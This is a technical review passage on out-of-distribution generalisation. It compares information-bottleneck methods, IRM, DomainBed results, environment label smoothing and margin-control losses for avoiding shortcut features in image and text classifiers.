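*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) shows with two counterexamples that the assumption about noise is important. In one, the stable feature takes six equally likely values, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4, and its sign gives the label. Its entropy is 2.58 bits. The shortcut also predicts the label perfectly in training, so it satisfies the IRM constraint, but it takes only two values in each environment and has an entropy of 1 bit. Its sign is reversed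 in the test environment, so a classifier that uses it gets every answer wrong. Deng and Jia proved that all four methods fail whenever the shortcut separates the classes linearly across the training environments and has lower entropy than the stable features.

They also argue that support overlap is a stronger assumption than necessary. It is enough that every linear rule that is best for the stable features in training stays best for them in the new environment. For example, new cows can look unlike any training cow if they lie further from the boundary.

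### Variance in place of entropy

Entropy is difficult to minimise in a neural network, so Ahuja and colleagues penalised variance instead. Their loss is

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ · Var(Φ) ],

where Φ is the model's output or the activations of an internal layer. Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM, and setting γ to zero gives IRM.

The justification is that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any continuous distribution with the same variance. The entropy is therefore at most ½ log₂(2πe · Var), and lowering the variance lowers this limit. But the limit can be far from the actual amount of information. A score that is always +5 or −5 has a variance of 25 but holds at most 1 bit. A score with a thousand equally likely levels between −1 and 1 has a variance of only 0.33 but can hold about 10 bits.

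A network can also reduce the variance of an internal layer by shrinking all its activations, and the next layer can scale them back up without losing information. This could have happened in the Coloured MNIST experiments, where Ahuja and colleagues found the variance penalty much more effective on the penultimate layer than on the output, but the theorem concerns the entropy of the output. An improvement from the penalty is therefore not direct evidence that the model kept less information about its input.

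In the cow-and-camel example, the penalty works in a way that has little to do with counting bits. Write x = u + v for the margin on pictures with the usual background and y = u − v for the margin on the others. With the exponential loss that Ahuja and colleagues analysed, the total is

0.9 · (e^(−x) + γx²) + 0.1 · (e^(−y) + γy²).

Both brackets contain the same function, so the best x equals the best y. That is only possible if v = 0, which means the classifier ignores the background.

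Without the penalty, both margins keep growing. The usual pictures are nine times as common, so x starts to grow faster than y. In the idealised version of gradient descent that Ahuja and colleagues used, v approaches about 1.1 while u grows with the logarithm of the training time. The background's share of the score eventually becomes negligible, but v would take about e^110 units of time to fall below 1% of u. In their example, the ratio of v to u falls to 0.001 or less with the penalty, but is still at least 0.09 without it after the same time. So even when cross-entropy training succeeds in theory, because every combination of animal and background occurs in the training data, the model may still rely on the background after any practical amount of training.

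### Results

Ahuja and colleagues first tested the methods on small artificial problems with linear models. In Example 2, the model must tell cows from camels. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment, and the background feature values are about 100 times as large as the animal feature values. With three training environments, the error was 0.42 for cross-entropy training and 0.45 for IRM, both close to guessing, and 0.00 for IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

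With six environments, IB-ERM still had an error of only 0.02, but IB-IRM's error rose to 0.43. The theorem covers both methods in this setting, so IB-IRM's failure must come from the approximations or the training. Evidently, adding the IRMv1 penalty can cancel the benefit of the bottleneck.

As the theory predicts, IRM did better in two other problems where the stable features are partly informative. In Example 3 with six environments, the error was 0.33 with cross-entropy training, 0.26 with IB-ERM, 0.14 with IRM and 0.19 with IB-IRM. With three environments, all four methods performed about as well as guessing.

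The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the image datasets.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| AC-CMNIST | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

CS-CMNIST is the best evidence for the bottleneck among the image datasets. The gain of 11.5 points is large compared with the variation between runs, and Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings without using data from the test environment. However, a model trained on images whose colours had no link to the digits reached 99.0%, so the bottleneck closed less than a third of the gap.

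The rise from 16.8% to 50.2% on AC-CMNIST only brought accuracy to about what a model scores by always giving the same answer, since the task has two classes of about equal size. The bottleneck seems to have stopped the model from using the colour without making it use the shape. IRM reached 67.0%, close to the 70.4% of a model trained without the link between colour and label.

The AC-CMNIST figures also depend on choosing the penalty strengths with labelled data from the test environment, which nobody has in practice when that environment is still unknown. When Ahuja and colleagues used only data from the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. Selecting on those data favours the colour shortcut, because a model that uses colour is right about 85% of the time on them and a model that uses shape at most 75%. Deng and Jia's results on a smaller dataset built with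 the same percentages were also much worse: 9.9% for both cross-entropy training and IB-ERM, 20.4% for IRM and 43.8% for IB-IRM.

Terra Incognita uses wildlife camera pictures from Beery and colleagues. The models trained on pictures from three camera locations and had to recognise nine kinds of animal, or an empty scene, at a fourth. IB-ERM's 6.6-point advantage may not hold for other cameras, because it comes from three runs and a single test location, and the cross-entropy runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

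The COCO test used ten classes of everyday objects. Each class had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, and the test pictures had colours that never appeared in training. In theory, cross-entropy training should fail here and the bottleneck should help, because the shortcut takes new values. IB-ERM raised accuracy by 9 points over four runs, without tuning the penalty, and IB-IRM raised it by 2.4. The simpler IB-ERM did better than IB-IRM on both sets of photographs, even though IB-IRM is the recommended method, according to the theory, for unknown cases.

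### Problems with the invariance penalty

IRMv1 itself may be part of the reason. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that earlier criticisms of IRMv1 also apply to IB-IRM, because it uses the same penalty.

A network that fits its training data very well can make the IRMv1 penalty almost zero. If it classifies every training picture correctly with a margin of 10, the derivative in the penalty is about −0.0005, and its square is about 0.0000002. These values are the same whether the network classifies by the animals or by the grass, so the penalty hardly affects which features it uses.

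Theoretical criticisms of IRM support the same conclusion. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, outside the linear setting, a classifier can be extremely close to optimal on the IRM objective and still rely on unstable features for most test inputs. It then does worse than chance on data that differ enough from the training environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found that the linear form of IRM behind IRMv1 can miss stable relationships even in very simple problems, and can therefore generalise worse than ordinary training. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that the approximation allows predictors that the original constraint would reject, and that training selects them if they have a lower training loss.

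Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. The regression example suggests one reason. The best coefficient for the shortcut was 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other, and random variation in a small dataset could easily hide or produce a difference that small.

Even with enough data, IRM can still rely on shortcuts. According to *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021), some shortcuts may, in combination, happen to have the same best classifier in all the training environments, and IRM can then select them over the stable features if they separate the classes by a larger margin.

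Researchers have proposed many replacements for the penalty, such as penalising differences in loss between environments. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) reviews them and concludes that a large gap remains between ideal IRM and the versions people can train. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) again found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and can overfit by relying on shortcuts. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) keeps IRM but, like IB-IRM, adds an entropy term to filter out the shortcuts that IRM accepts.

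### From linear models to photographs

The theorems about the bottleneck assume that the input is a linear mixture of stable features and shortcuts, but the relation between an animal's shape and the pixels of a photograph is far from linear. Ahuja and colleagues suggest first recovering the underlying features from the pixels and then applying their linear method. They note that existing ways of recovering these features need strong assumptions about how the features depend on one another.

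The choice of method also depends on how people labelled the data. Ahuja and colleagues treat Terra Incognita and COCO as fully informative because they assume the labellers did not need the background. This is plausible for a clear picture of a raccoon. It is less plausible for a dark shape at night, which a labeller may identify partly from the location, as in the earlier case of blurred pictures.

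When a shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, Deng and Jia propose getting extra labels from a person. Their algorithm trains a model with IB-ERM and finds the features the model uses. It then makes two versions of one example, with those features set to opposite extremes and everything else unchanged, and a person labels both. If the labels are the same, the features were a shortcut, so the algorithm removes them and trains again. This works even with a single environment, and Deng and Jia proved that it finds the stable features in the linear setting. On their version of Coloured MNIST, it reached 60.0%, the only result above chance. Applying it to photographs would require altered pictures that a person can still recognise.

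## Bottlenecks and softened labels on domain-generalisation benchmarks

Ahuja and colleagues reported IB-ERM's results on wildlife photos for only one test location. A stricter test holds out each environment in turn, covers several datasets, and gives every method the same tuning budget. In such tests, well-tuned cross-entropy training has been hard to beat, and the best-documented bottleneck method improved on it by less than two percentage points.

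### How DomainBed tests a method

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that initially covered nine training methods and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are versions of MNIST, one with coloured digits and one with rotated digits. The others include Terra Incognita and PACS, which has the same seven classes in four styles, such as photographs and sketches.

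1. Hide one environment and train on the others, using 20 random choices of settings such as the learning rate and the penalty strength.
2. Choose one of the 20 models by a fixed rule, and measure its accuracy on the hidden environment.
3. Repeat this with each environment hidden in turn, and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks.

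They compared three rules for choosing a model:

- **Training-environment validation** picks the model that is most accurate on held-back images from the training environments. It assumes that the new environment resembles them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and tests each model on the environment it missed. The settings with the best average win, and a final model trains on all the training environments.
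- **Oracle selection** uses labelled images from the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could help.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the seven datasets. CORAL and MMD push the features from different environments towards the same distribution.

| Selection rule | Cross-entropy training | IRM | Best of the nine |
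|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat cross-entropy training by more than one point under any selection rule. IRM did have one clear success, on Coloured MNIST with oracle selection, where it scored 70.2% against 58.5% for cross-entropy training. With training-environment validation, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. As in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut in the validation images probably misled the selection. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this problem is common on DomainBed.

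### Why cross-entropy training is hard to beat

One reason is that earlier papers used weak baselines. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's cross-entropy models beat the best published results on all four datasets they compared, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They credit a larger network, strong random alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. These changes would help other methods too, but when every method had them, the other methods' advantage mostly disappeared. *ERM++* (2023) tuned cross-entropy training further and outperformed all the recent methods in its comparison.

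The datasets may also limit how much these methods can help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how an image relates to its label. A method that searches for relations that change between environments may therefore find few. They also describe altering images as a way to remove features. If random recolouring has already made a model ignore colour, a bottleneck has less to remove.

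Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) found in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that domain-generalisation methods were largely ineffective when some training labels were wrong. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, one recent method's accuracy on unseen environments fell from 69.1% to 52.0% when 40% of the labels were wrong.

### The invariant information bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, combined a bottleneck with the idea behind IRM and tested the result on DomainBed. Their method, IIB, seeks a representation Z of the image X that maximises

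I(Z;Y) − λ · I(Y;E|Z) − β · I(X;Z).

The first and last terms form the ordinary information bottleneck. The middle term is the information that the environment E adds about the label Y once Z is known. It is zero exactly when Z meets the definition of a stable feature.

To estimate the middle term, Li and colleagues train two predictors of the label. The shared predictor receives only Z, while the environment-aware predictor receives Z and the environment. If knowing the environment improves the predictions, the relation between Z and the label must differ between environments. The difference between the two losses estimates I(Y;E|Z), because

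I(Y;E|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z,E),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. The encoder that produces Z then trains to shrink this difference, as well as the shared predictor's loss and the KL term from VIB. Unlike IRMv1, this also works with non-linear classifiers.

The difference between the two predictors' uncertainty can be very small. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, and that a watermark matches the recorded label 90% of the time in one country and 80% in another. Given only the watermark, the shared predictor has 0.610 bits of uncertainty left, and the environment-aware predictor has 0.595, a difference of about 0.014 bits. The watermark carries 0.39 bits about the label, and the shape carries only 0.19. If β is negligible, λ must be above about 14 for shape to score higher than the watermark, and above about 24 for it to score higher than the two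 together. Li and colleagues searched values of λ from 1 to 100. Such a small difference would also be hard to measure in a small dataset.

### Pseudo-invariant features and geometric skews

Li and colleagues added the bottleneck because IRM has two known weaknesses.

A pseudo-invariant feature is a shortcut, or a combination of shortcuts, that looks stable because there are too few training environments to expose it. Suppose the watermark matches the label 90% of the time in one country and 80% in the other, while a colour tint matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Neither cue is stable by itself, but the number of the two that indicate "cow" has the same relation to the label in both countries, so the middle term is zero for this count. In a third country, both cues could be useless. In linear models, each additional environment can expose roughly one shortcut feature.

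A geometric skew comes from the way classifiers fit their training data, and it can make them use the background even when shape alone would classify every picture correctly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures show an animal on its usual background and 100 do not. A max-margin classifier separates the classes using the smallest possible weights, and the weights it needs tend to grow with the number of pictures. Classifying all 1,000 pictures by shape may therefore take larger weights than classifying only the 100 exceptions by shape. So the classifier uses the background for most pictures and just enough shape to get the exceptions right.

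Li and colleagues address both problems with the bottleneck term, which removes redundant shortcuts as in the earlier examples. If shape determines the label, also storing the count of cues would use 0.96 bits and add no information about the label.

The argument fails if shape is only partly informative. With 25% of the labels wrong, the count carries 0.61 bits about the label and shape carries 0.19. The middle term does not penalise the count, and no value of β makes shape alone the best choice, because the count scores higher than shape when β is small and an empty representation scores higher when β is large. The bottleneck can't reveal that the count is unreliable, though training on more environments could.

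### Results that depend on the baseline

Li and colleagues tested IIB on CS-CMNIST, the ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST in which colour is redundant given shape. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures with added coloured lines. Each class had its own line pattern, which appeared in half of its training pictures, and the test pictures had no lines. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with Ahuja and colleagues' figures for comparison.

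| Method | CS-CMNIST (Li) | CS-CMNIST (Ahuja) | CIFAR-10 with lines (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 11.2 | 60.3 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| IB-ERM | 58.5 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| IB-IRM | 71.8 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| IIB without the middle term | 69.5 | – | 69.5 |
| IIB without the bottleneck | 66.9 | – | 66.9 |
| IIB | 74.2 | – | 71.0 |

On CS-CMNIST, accuracy falls by 4.7 points without the middle term and by 7.3 without the bottleneck, so both terms appear to help. But each reduced version has the same test result on both datasets, to two decimal places and including the margin of error, so at least one pair of results is probably a copying mistake. The full method's margin of error on CS-CMNIST is also large, at 4.8 points.

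The larger problem is that the baselines disagree. Cross-entropy training scored 11.2% in Li and colleagues' paper and 60.3% in Ahuja and colleagues', although both describe the same procedure for making the data. Li and colleagues held back 20% of the training images for validation, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Ahuja and colleagues got 58.6% with the same split.

A model that uses only colour would score about 95% on validation images, which come from the two training environments, and 10% on test images, where the colours are random. Li and colleagues' cross-entropy model scored 95.4% and 11.2%, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about shape. Ahuja and colleagues' model must have learned something about shape, probably because its network or training differed, for example in the learning rate or the number of steps. Ahuja and colleagues give these details for CS-CMNIST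 (three convolutional layers and 2,000 steps), but Li and colleagues' paper does not, so the cause remains uncertain.

The IB-IRM result, in contrast, is 71.79 ± 0.70 in both papers. Li and colleagues probably copied it, so their table probably mixes results from two different set-ups. IIB beats IB-ERM by 15.8 points using Li and colleagues' IB-ERM result, but by only 2.4 points, within IIB's margin of error, using Ahuja and colleagues' result. A gain over cross-entropy training therefore means little unless both results came from the same code, network and tuning budget.

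DomainBed should reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove it. With leave-one-environment-out validation, IIB averaged 64.9% over the seven datasets, compared with 64.0% for the best of 13 other methods and 63.2% for cross-entropy training. (The paper's abstract puts the gain over other methods at 0.9%, which matches the results, but its list of contributions puts it at 0.7%.)

IIB's lead over cross-entropy training is so small that it depends on which baseline figures one uses. MMD averaged 64.7% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study but 60.7% in Li and colleagues' table, mainly because its accuracy on DomainNet was 23.4% rather than 39.3%. That difference lowers the seven-dataset average by 2.3 points, which is more than IIB's lead. On Terra Incognita, IIB's 45.8% is higher than the 41.4% that Li and colleagues list for cross-entropy training, but lower than the 46.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz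 reported for it. Li and colleagues also left out CORAL, which had the best average under training-environment validation.

They suggest that IIB does better on larger datasets because the bottleneck removes more noise from shortcuts there. But PACS, one of their "larger" datasets, has about 10,000 images, while Rotated MNIST, one of the "small" ones, has 70,000. The bottleneck strength, β, also needs careful tuning. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 97.3% to 63.2%.

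### A bottleneck that compares classes across environments

Du, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced MetaVIB in *Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*. In each round of training, MetaVIB treats one training environment as unseen. It replaces VIB's fixed reference distribution with one for each class, so the encoding of a cow image from the "unseen" environment has to match a distribution that the network infers from cow images in the other environments. It also infers the classifier's weights from those environments and trains the whole model to predict well on the "unseen" one.

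With one reference distribution per class, the KL term is an upper bound on I(Z;X|Y), the quantity that CEB penalises. Unlike in CEB, the reference comes from other environments, so the term directly penalises features that distinguish a sketched cow from a photographed one. If cows stood on grass in every environment, the reference would include grass, and the term wouldn't remove the background. Du and colleagues report that MetaVIB outperformed earlier methods on three benchmarks. Li and colleagues did not include it in their DomainBed comparison.

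### Softening environment labels

*Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes environment label smoothing, which is easy to confuse with ordinary label smoothing. It modifies DANN, which trains a discriminator network to identify the environment from an image's features. DANN also trains the encoder to classify the image while making the discriminator fail, which should remove features that reveal the environment.

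With M environments, environment label smoothing changes the discriminator's target to γ for the true environment and (1 − γ)/(M − 1) for each of the others. The class labels stay hard, so the smoothing does not limit the margin between classes such as cow and camel.

It also doesn't push the encoder to discard more. For two environments and an ideal discriminator, DANN minimises a measure of the difference between the feature distributions P and Q. With smoothing, it compares two mixtures instead:

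γP + (1 − γ)Q and γQ + (1 − γ)P.

This is ordinary DANN at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.5 the mixtures are identical, so the discriminator has no effect and only cross-entropy training remains. Smoothing therefore weakens the pressure to remove information about the environment. Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothing helps because an overconfident discriminator gives the encoder unstable or vanishing gradients, and because environment labels can be wrong or arbitrary. When only 20% of the environment labels were correct, smoothing improved DANN's accuracy by more than 5 points.

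They tested it on PACS, another set of photographs called VLCS, and parts of WILDS, which *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) describes as a collection of ten datasets from real-world applications. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy training | DANN | DANN with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.2 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| VLCS | 77.8 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Online comments (worst group) | 56.0 | 61.7 | 66.0 |
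| Product reviews (10th percentile) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
| Cell images (new batches) | 29.9 | 19.2 | 21.2 |

Smoothing improved DANN every time, but cross-entropy training still did much better on the cell images and equally well on the reviews. On the comments, worst-group accuracy was higher but average accuracy was lower, at 88.4% against 92.2% for cross-entropy training.

### Few tests of ordinary label smoothing

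Direct tests of class-label smoothing on DomainBed or WILDS are scarce. Neither Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz nor Li and colleagues included it in their comparisons. *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) includes it in a comparison, but for domain adaptation, where the model also trains on unlabelled images from the target environment.

*Domain-Generalizable Multiple-Domain Clustering* (2023) contains the closest test on similar data, in which the model groups images without class labels. Smoothing raised average accuracy on PACS from 49.0% to 51.6%, left it at 25.0% on Office-Home and lowered it from 40.4% to 39.2% on Office-31. Most of the PACS gain came from photographs, where accuracy rose from 56.8% to 66.6%, but it fell slightly in two of the other three styles. For supervised classifiers, the best available evidence is still Roschewitz and colleagues' study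 of realistic shifts, in which all the losses gave similar accuracy.

### Large-scale pretraining

Most recent methods start from a network such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) examined how much of these methods' accuracy comes from this pretraining. They measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its class name before further training. This score strongly predicted accuracy after further training, which was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and almost perfect for the best-matched ones.

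They then split five DomainBed datasets by this score. On well-matched images, some methods outperformed a model trained on the target environment. On poorly matched images, every tested method struggled, and recent methods did no better than older ones. MIRO, one of the stronger older methods, works in nearly the opposite way to a bottleneck, because it keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network instead of compressing them.

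The variety of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural images or only on renditions such as drawings, and its generalisation to the other kind fell to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet. A pretrained model may therefore have already seen images like those in a test environment. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores of large multimodal models on VLCS and Office-Home largely to overlap between training and test data, which is much less of a problem in Terra Incognita.

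Comparisons of bottlenecks or label smoothing with large-scale pretraining are also scarce. Teterwak and colleagues' poorly matched images would be a good test of whether either method adds anything to a pretrained network. A bottleneck could remove shortcuts the network has learned but could not supply features the network lacks.

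## Keeping margins equal to avoid shortcuts: birds, faces and online comments

As with the geometric skews described earlier, a network can rely on a shortcut even when a stable feature would let it classify every training example correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to how cross-entropy training enlarges margins. They propose losses that push every example towards the same margin instead. Label smoothing also does this when there are two classes, so their argument is a reason to expect it to reduce reliance on shortcuts, although they did not test label smoothing.

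### A task that the stable feature can solve

Puli and colleagues built an artificial task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of 300 numbers:

- The first is the shortcut, 10·z. In training, z equals y in 90% of examples and −y in the rest.
- The second is the stable feature, which always equals y.
- The other 298 are random noise, unrelated to the label.

A linear model that puts all its weight on the second number makes no mistakes. In the test data, z equals y only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on the shortcut does worse than guessing.

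A linear model trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. The model had used the shortcut where it worked and, in the 100 or so training examples where it didn't, memorised noise that was no help on new examples.

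Ahuja and colleagues analyse a cow-and-camel example in which a model trained with cross-entropy eventually learns to ignore the background. Puli and colleagues point out that this analysis includes no noise dimensions, so the model has nothing to memorise.

Weight decay, the usual remedy for memorising, did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, a very weak penalty on the weights raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it below the level reached with no penalty. The shortcut's values are ten times as large as the stable feature's, so a model can use the shortcut with smaller weights. A small neural network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions also scored below 40%.

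### Why a large margin can favour the shortcut

With two labels, the margin is m = y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's output. If a linear model can separate the classes, cross-entropy training gradually turns its weights towards the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

A model can favor the shortcut when, for example, there are 10,000 training examples, the shortcut is wrong for only 10 of them, and there are 5,000 noise dimensions.

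1. Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
2. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives 9,990 examples a margin of 1 and the ten exceptions a margin of −1. The sum of squares is only 0.01.
3. Each exception now needs 2 more. The model can add a small multiple of that example's own noise to its weights. This raises the exception's margin by about 2 and changes the other margins by about zero on average, because the noise in different examples is almost unrelated. Doing this for all ten adds 10 · 4/5,000 = 0.008.
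4. The total is about 0.02, or about 0.04 with enough slack to cover random variation between examples.

A lower bound in Puli and colleagues' proof implies that any classifier that relies on the stable feature at least as much as on the shortcut must have a sum of squares of at least about 0.22 here. The max-margin solution therefore relies mainly on the shortcut, even though there are twice as many examples as dimensions.

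Their first theorem generalises this. Suppose there are n examples, k exceptions and d dimensions. The max-margin solution very probably relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and the shortcut's scale is above another constant times √(d/k). Its accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%.

The theorem does not cover the paper's own experiment. With the constants in the proof, 1,000 examples and 100 exceptions would require more than 4 billion dimensions, but the experiment used 300. The construction in the example above also fails at that size, since its sum of squares would be at least 0.01 + 4 · 100/298 = 1.35, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. The poor test accuracy may therefore come from the course of training rather than the solution it would eventually reach. The shortcut's large values make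 its weight grow first, and once the model has also memorised the exceptions, the remaining loss is too small to increase the stable feature's weight much. The result also depends on the number of dimensions, since with 200 instead of 300, the model still gave the shortcut some weight but classified every test example correctly.

### What equal margins guarantee

A model that gives the stable feature a weight of b and everything else a weight of zero has a margin of b on every example. Puli and colleagues' second theorem is the converse. If there are more training examples than dimensions and all the training margins are equal, the model puts all its weight on the stable feature.

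1. The margin is w_y + 10·w_z plus a noise term where the shortcut agrees with the label, and w_y − 10·w_z plus a noise term where it doesn't. Here w_y is the weight on the stable feature and w_z the weight on the shortcut.
2. The noise varies at random between examples. With more examples than dimensions, the model has too few weights to make all the noise terms come out at the values that equal margins require. The only way out is to give the noise no weight.
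3. The margins are then equal only if w_y + 10·w_z = w_y − 10·w_z, so w_z = 0.

Step 2 fails when there are more dimensions than examples, and a model can then keep the shortcut and use memorised noise to even out the margins. Step 3 needs at least one exception to the shortcut in the training data. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, a model that used only the ground would also have equal margins. The theorem also requires the stable feature to have exactly the same value for every example of a class, which is rarely true of real images.

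### Four losses that control the margin

Puli and colleagues call a loss "margin control" if it falls until the margin reaches some threshold and rises after that. Ordinary cross-entropy with two classes is the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which never stops falling. They tested four alternatives:

- **Spectral decoupling** adds λm² to the log-loss. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed it in 2021 to stop one quickly learned feature from holding back the others. If the model's outputs average zero, it is the same as IB-ERM's variance penalty applied to the output.
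- **Marg-log** adds λ·log(1 + m²), which grows more slowly.
- **σ-stitch** follows the log-loss up to a margin of u and its mirror image after that.
- **σ-damp** replaces m in the log-loss with m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function and T is a setting. The best margin is about 1.28T. (The paper's main text puts it at 0.278T, but that is the value after damping.)

On the artificial task, all four brought the linear model to perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy. The small neural network also reached 100%.

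### Label smoothing with two classes

With smoothing strength α and two classes, the target is 1 − α/2 for the correct class and α/2 for the other. The loss is therefore

(1 − α/2) · log(1 + e^(−m)) + (α/2) · log(1 + e^m).

Since log(1 + e^m) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)), this simplifies to

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (α/2) · m.

So label smoothing is the log-loss plus a charge proportional to the margin. Its slope is zero when 1/(1 + e^m) = α/2, which gives

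m = log( (1 − α/2) / (α/2) ).

For α = 0.1, this is the margin of about 2.9 from the earlier cows and camels example. The loss falls before this point and rises after it, so label smoothing fits the description of a margin-control loss. Puli and colleagues do not mention label smoothing, so this link is an inference from the formulas.

The formulas also suggest that label smoothing would equalize margins less strongly than spectral decoupling, because unequal margins raise its loss much less. With λ = 0.1, the spectral decoupling loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18, and a margin 1 higher raises it by 0.175. With α = 0.1, a margin 1 above the best raises the label smoothing loss by only 0.018.

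Some other ways of softening labels do not equalise margins. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) lists one of them, label relaxation, alongside label smoothing as a technique for noisy labels and miscalibration. Under label relaxation, the loss is zero for any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of α or less. All margins above a threshold therefore have the same loss, and training does not push them closer together.

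### Worst-group accuracy on three datasets

Puli and colleagues then tested the four losses on three standard datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | How it appears in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Is the bird a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water, out of 4,795 pictures |
| CelebA | Is the celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770 pictures |
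| CivilComments | Is the online comment toxic? | Mention of a group, such as women or Muslims | 16.4% of comments that mention a group are toxic, and 7.9% of the others |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the validation and test sets. Tuning on the validation set therefore leaks information about the test set.

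Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the strength of the shortcut. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied how often the background matched the bird in the training pictures. With cross-entropy training, worst-group accuracy was 84.4% when they matched 70% of the time, 71.3% when they matched 95% of the time (the standard rate) and 30.3% when they always matched.

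Puli and colleagues compared their losses with two methods that train in two stages. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) uses the first model to guess each example's group, then trains the second to produce similar encodings for examples with the same label but different guessed groups.

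None of these methods requires group labels during training, but choosing settings such as the learning rate may require them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The first number in each cell comes from choosing the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. The second comes from choosing them by the average accuracy over the classes, which requires no group labels.

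| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| JTT | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| CNC | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
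| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

All four losses beat cross-entropy training on every dataset, whether or not Puli and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings. Without group labels, which is the more realistic case because people often don't know what the shortcut is, the losses also beat both two-stage methods on every dataset. They were as fast as ordinary training, whereas JTT took two to six times as long per pass through the data and CNC took six to nine times as long. But each figure is the average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for cross-entropy training on CelebA was 9.4 points with group labels and 5.8 without.

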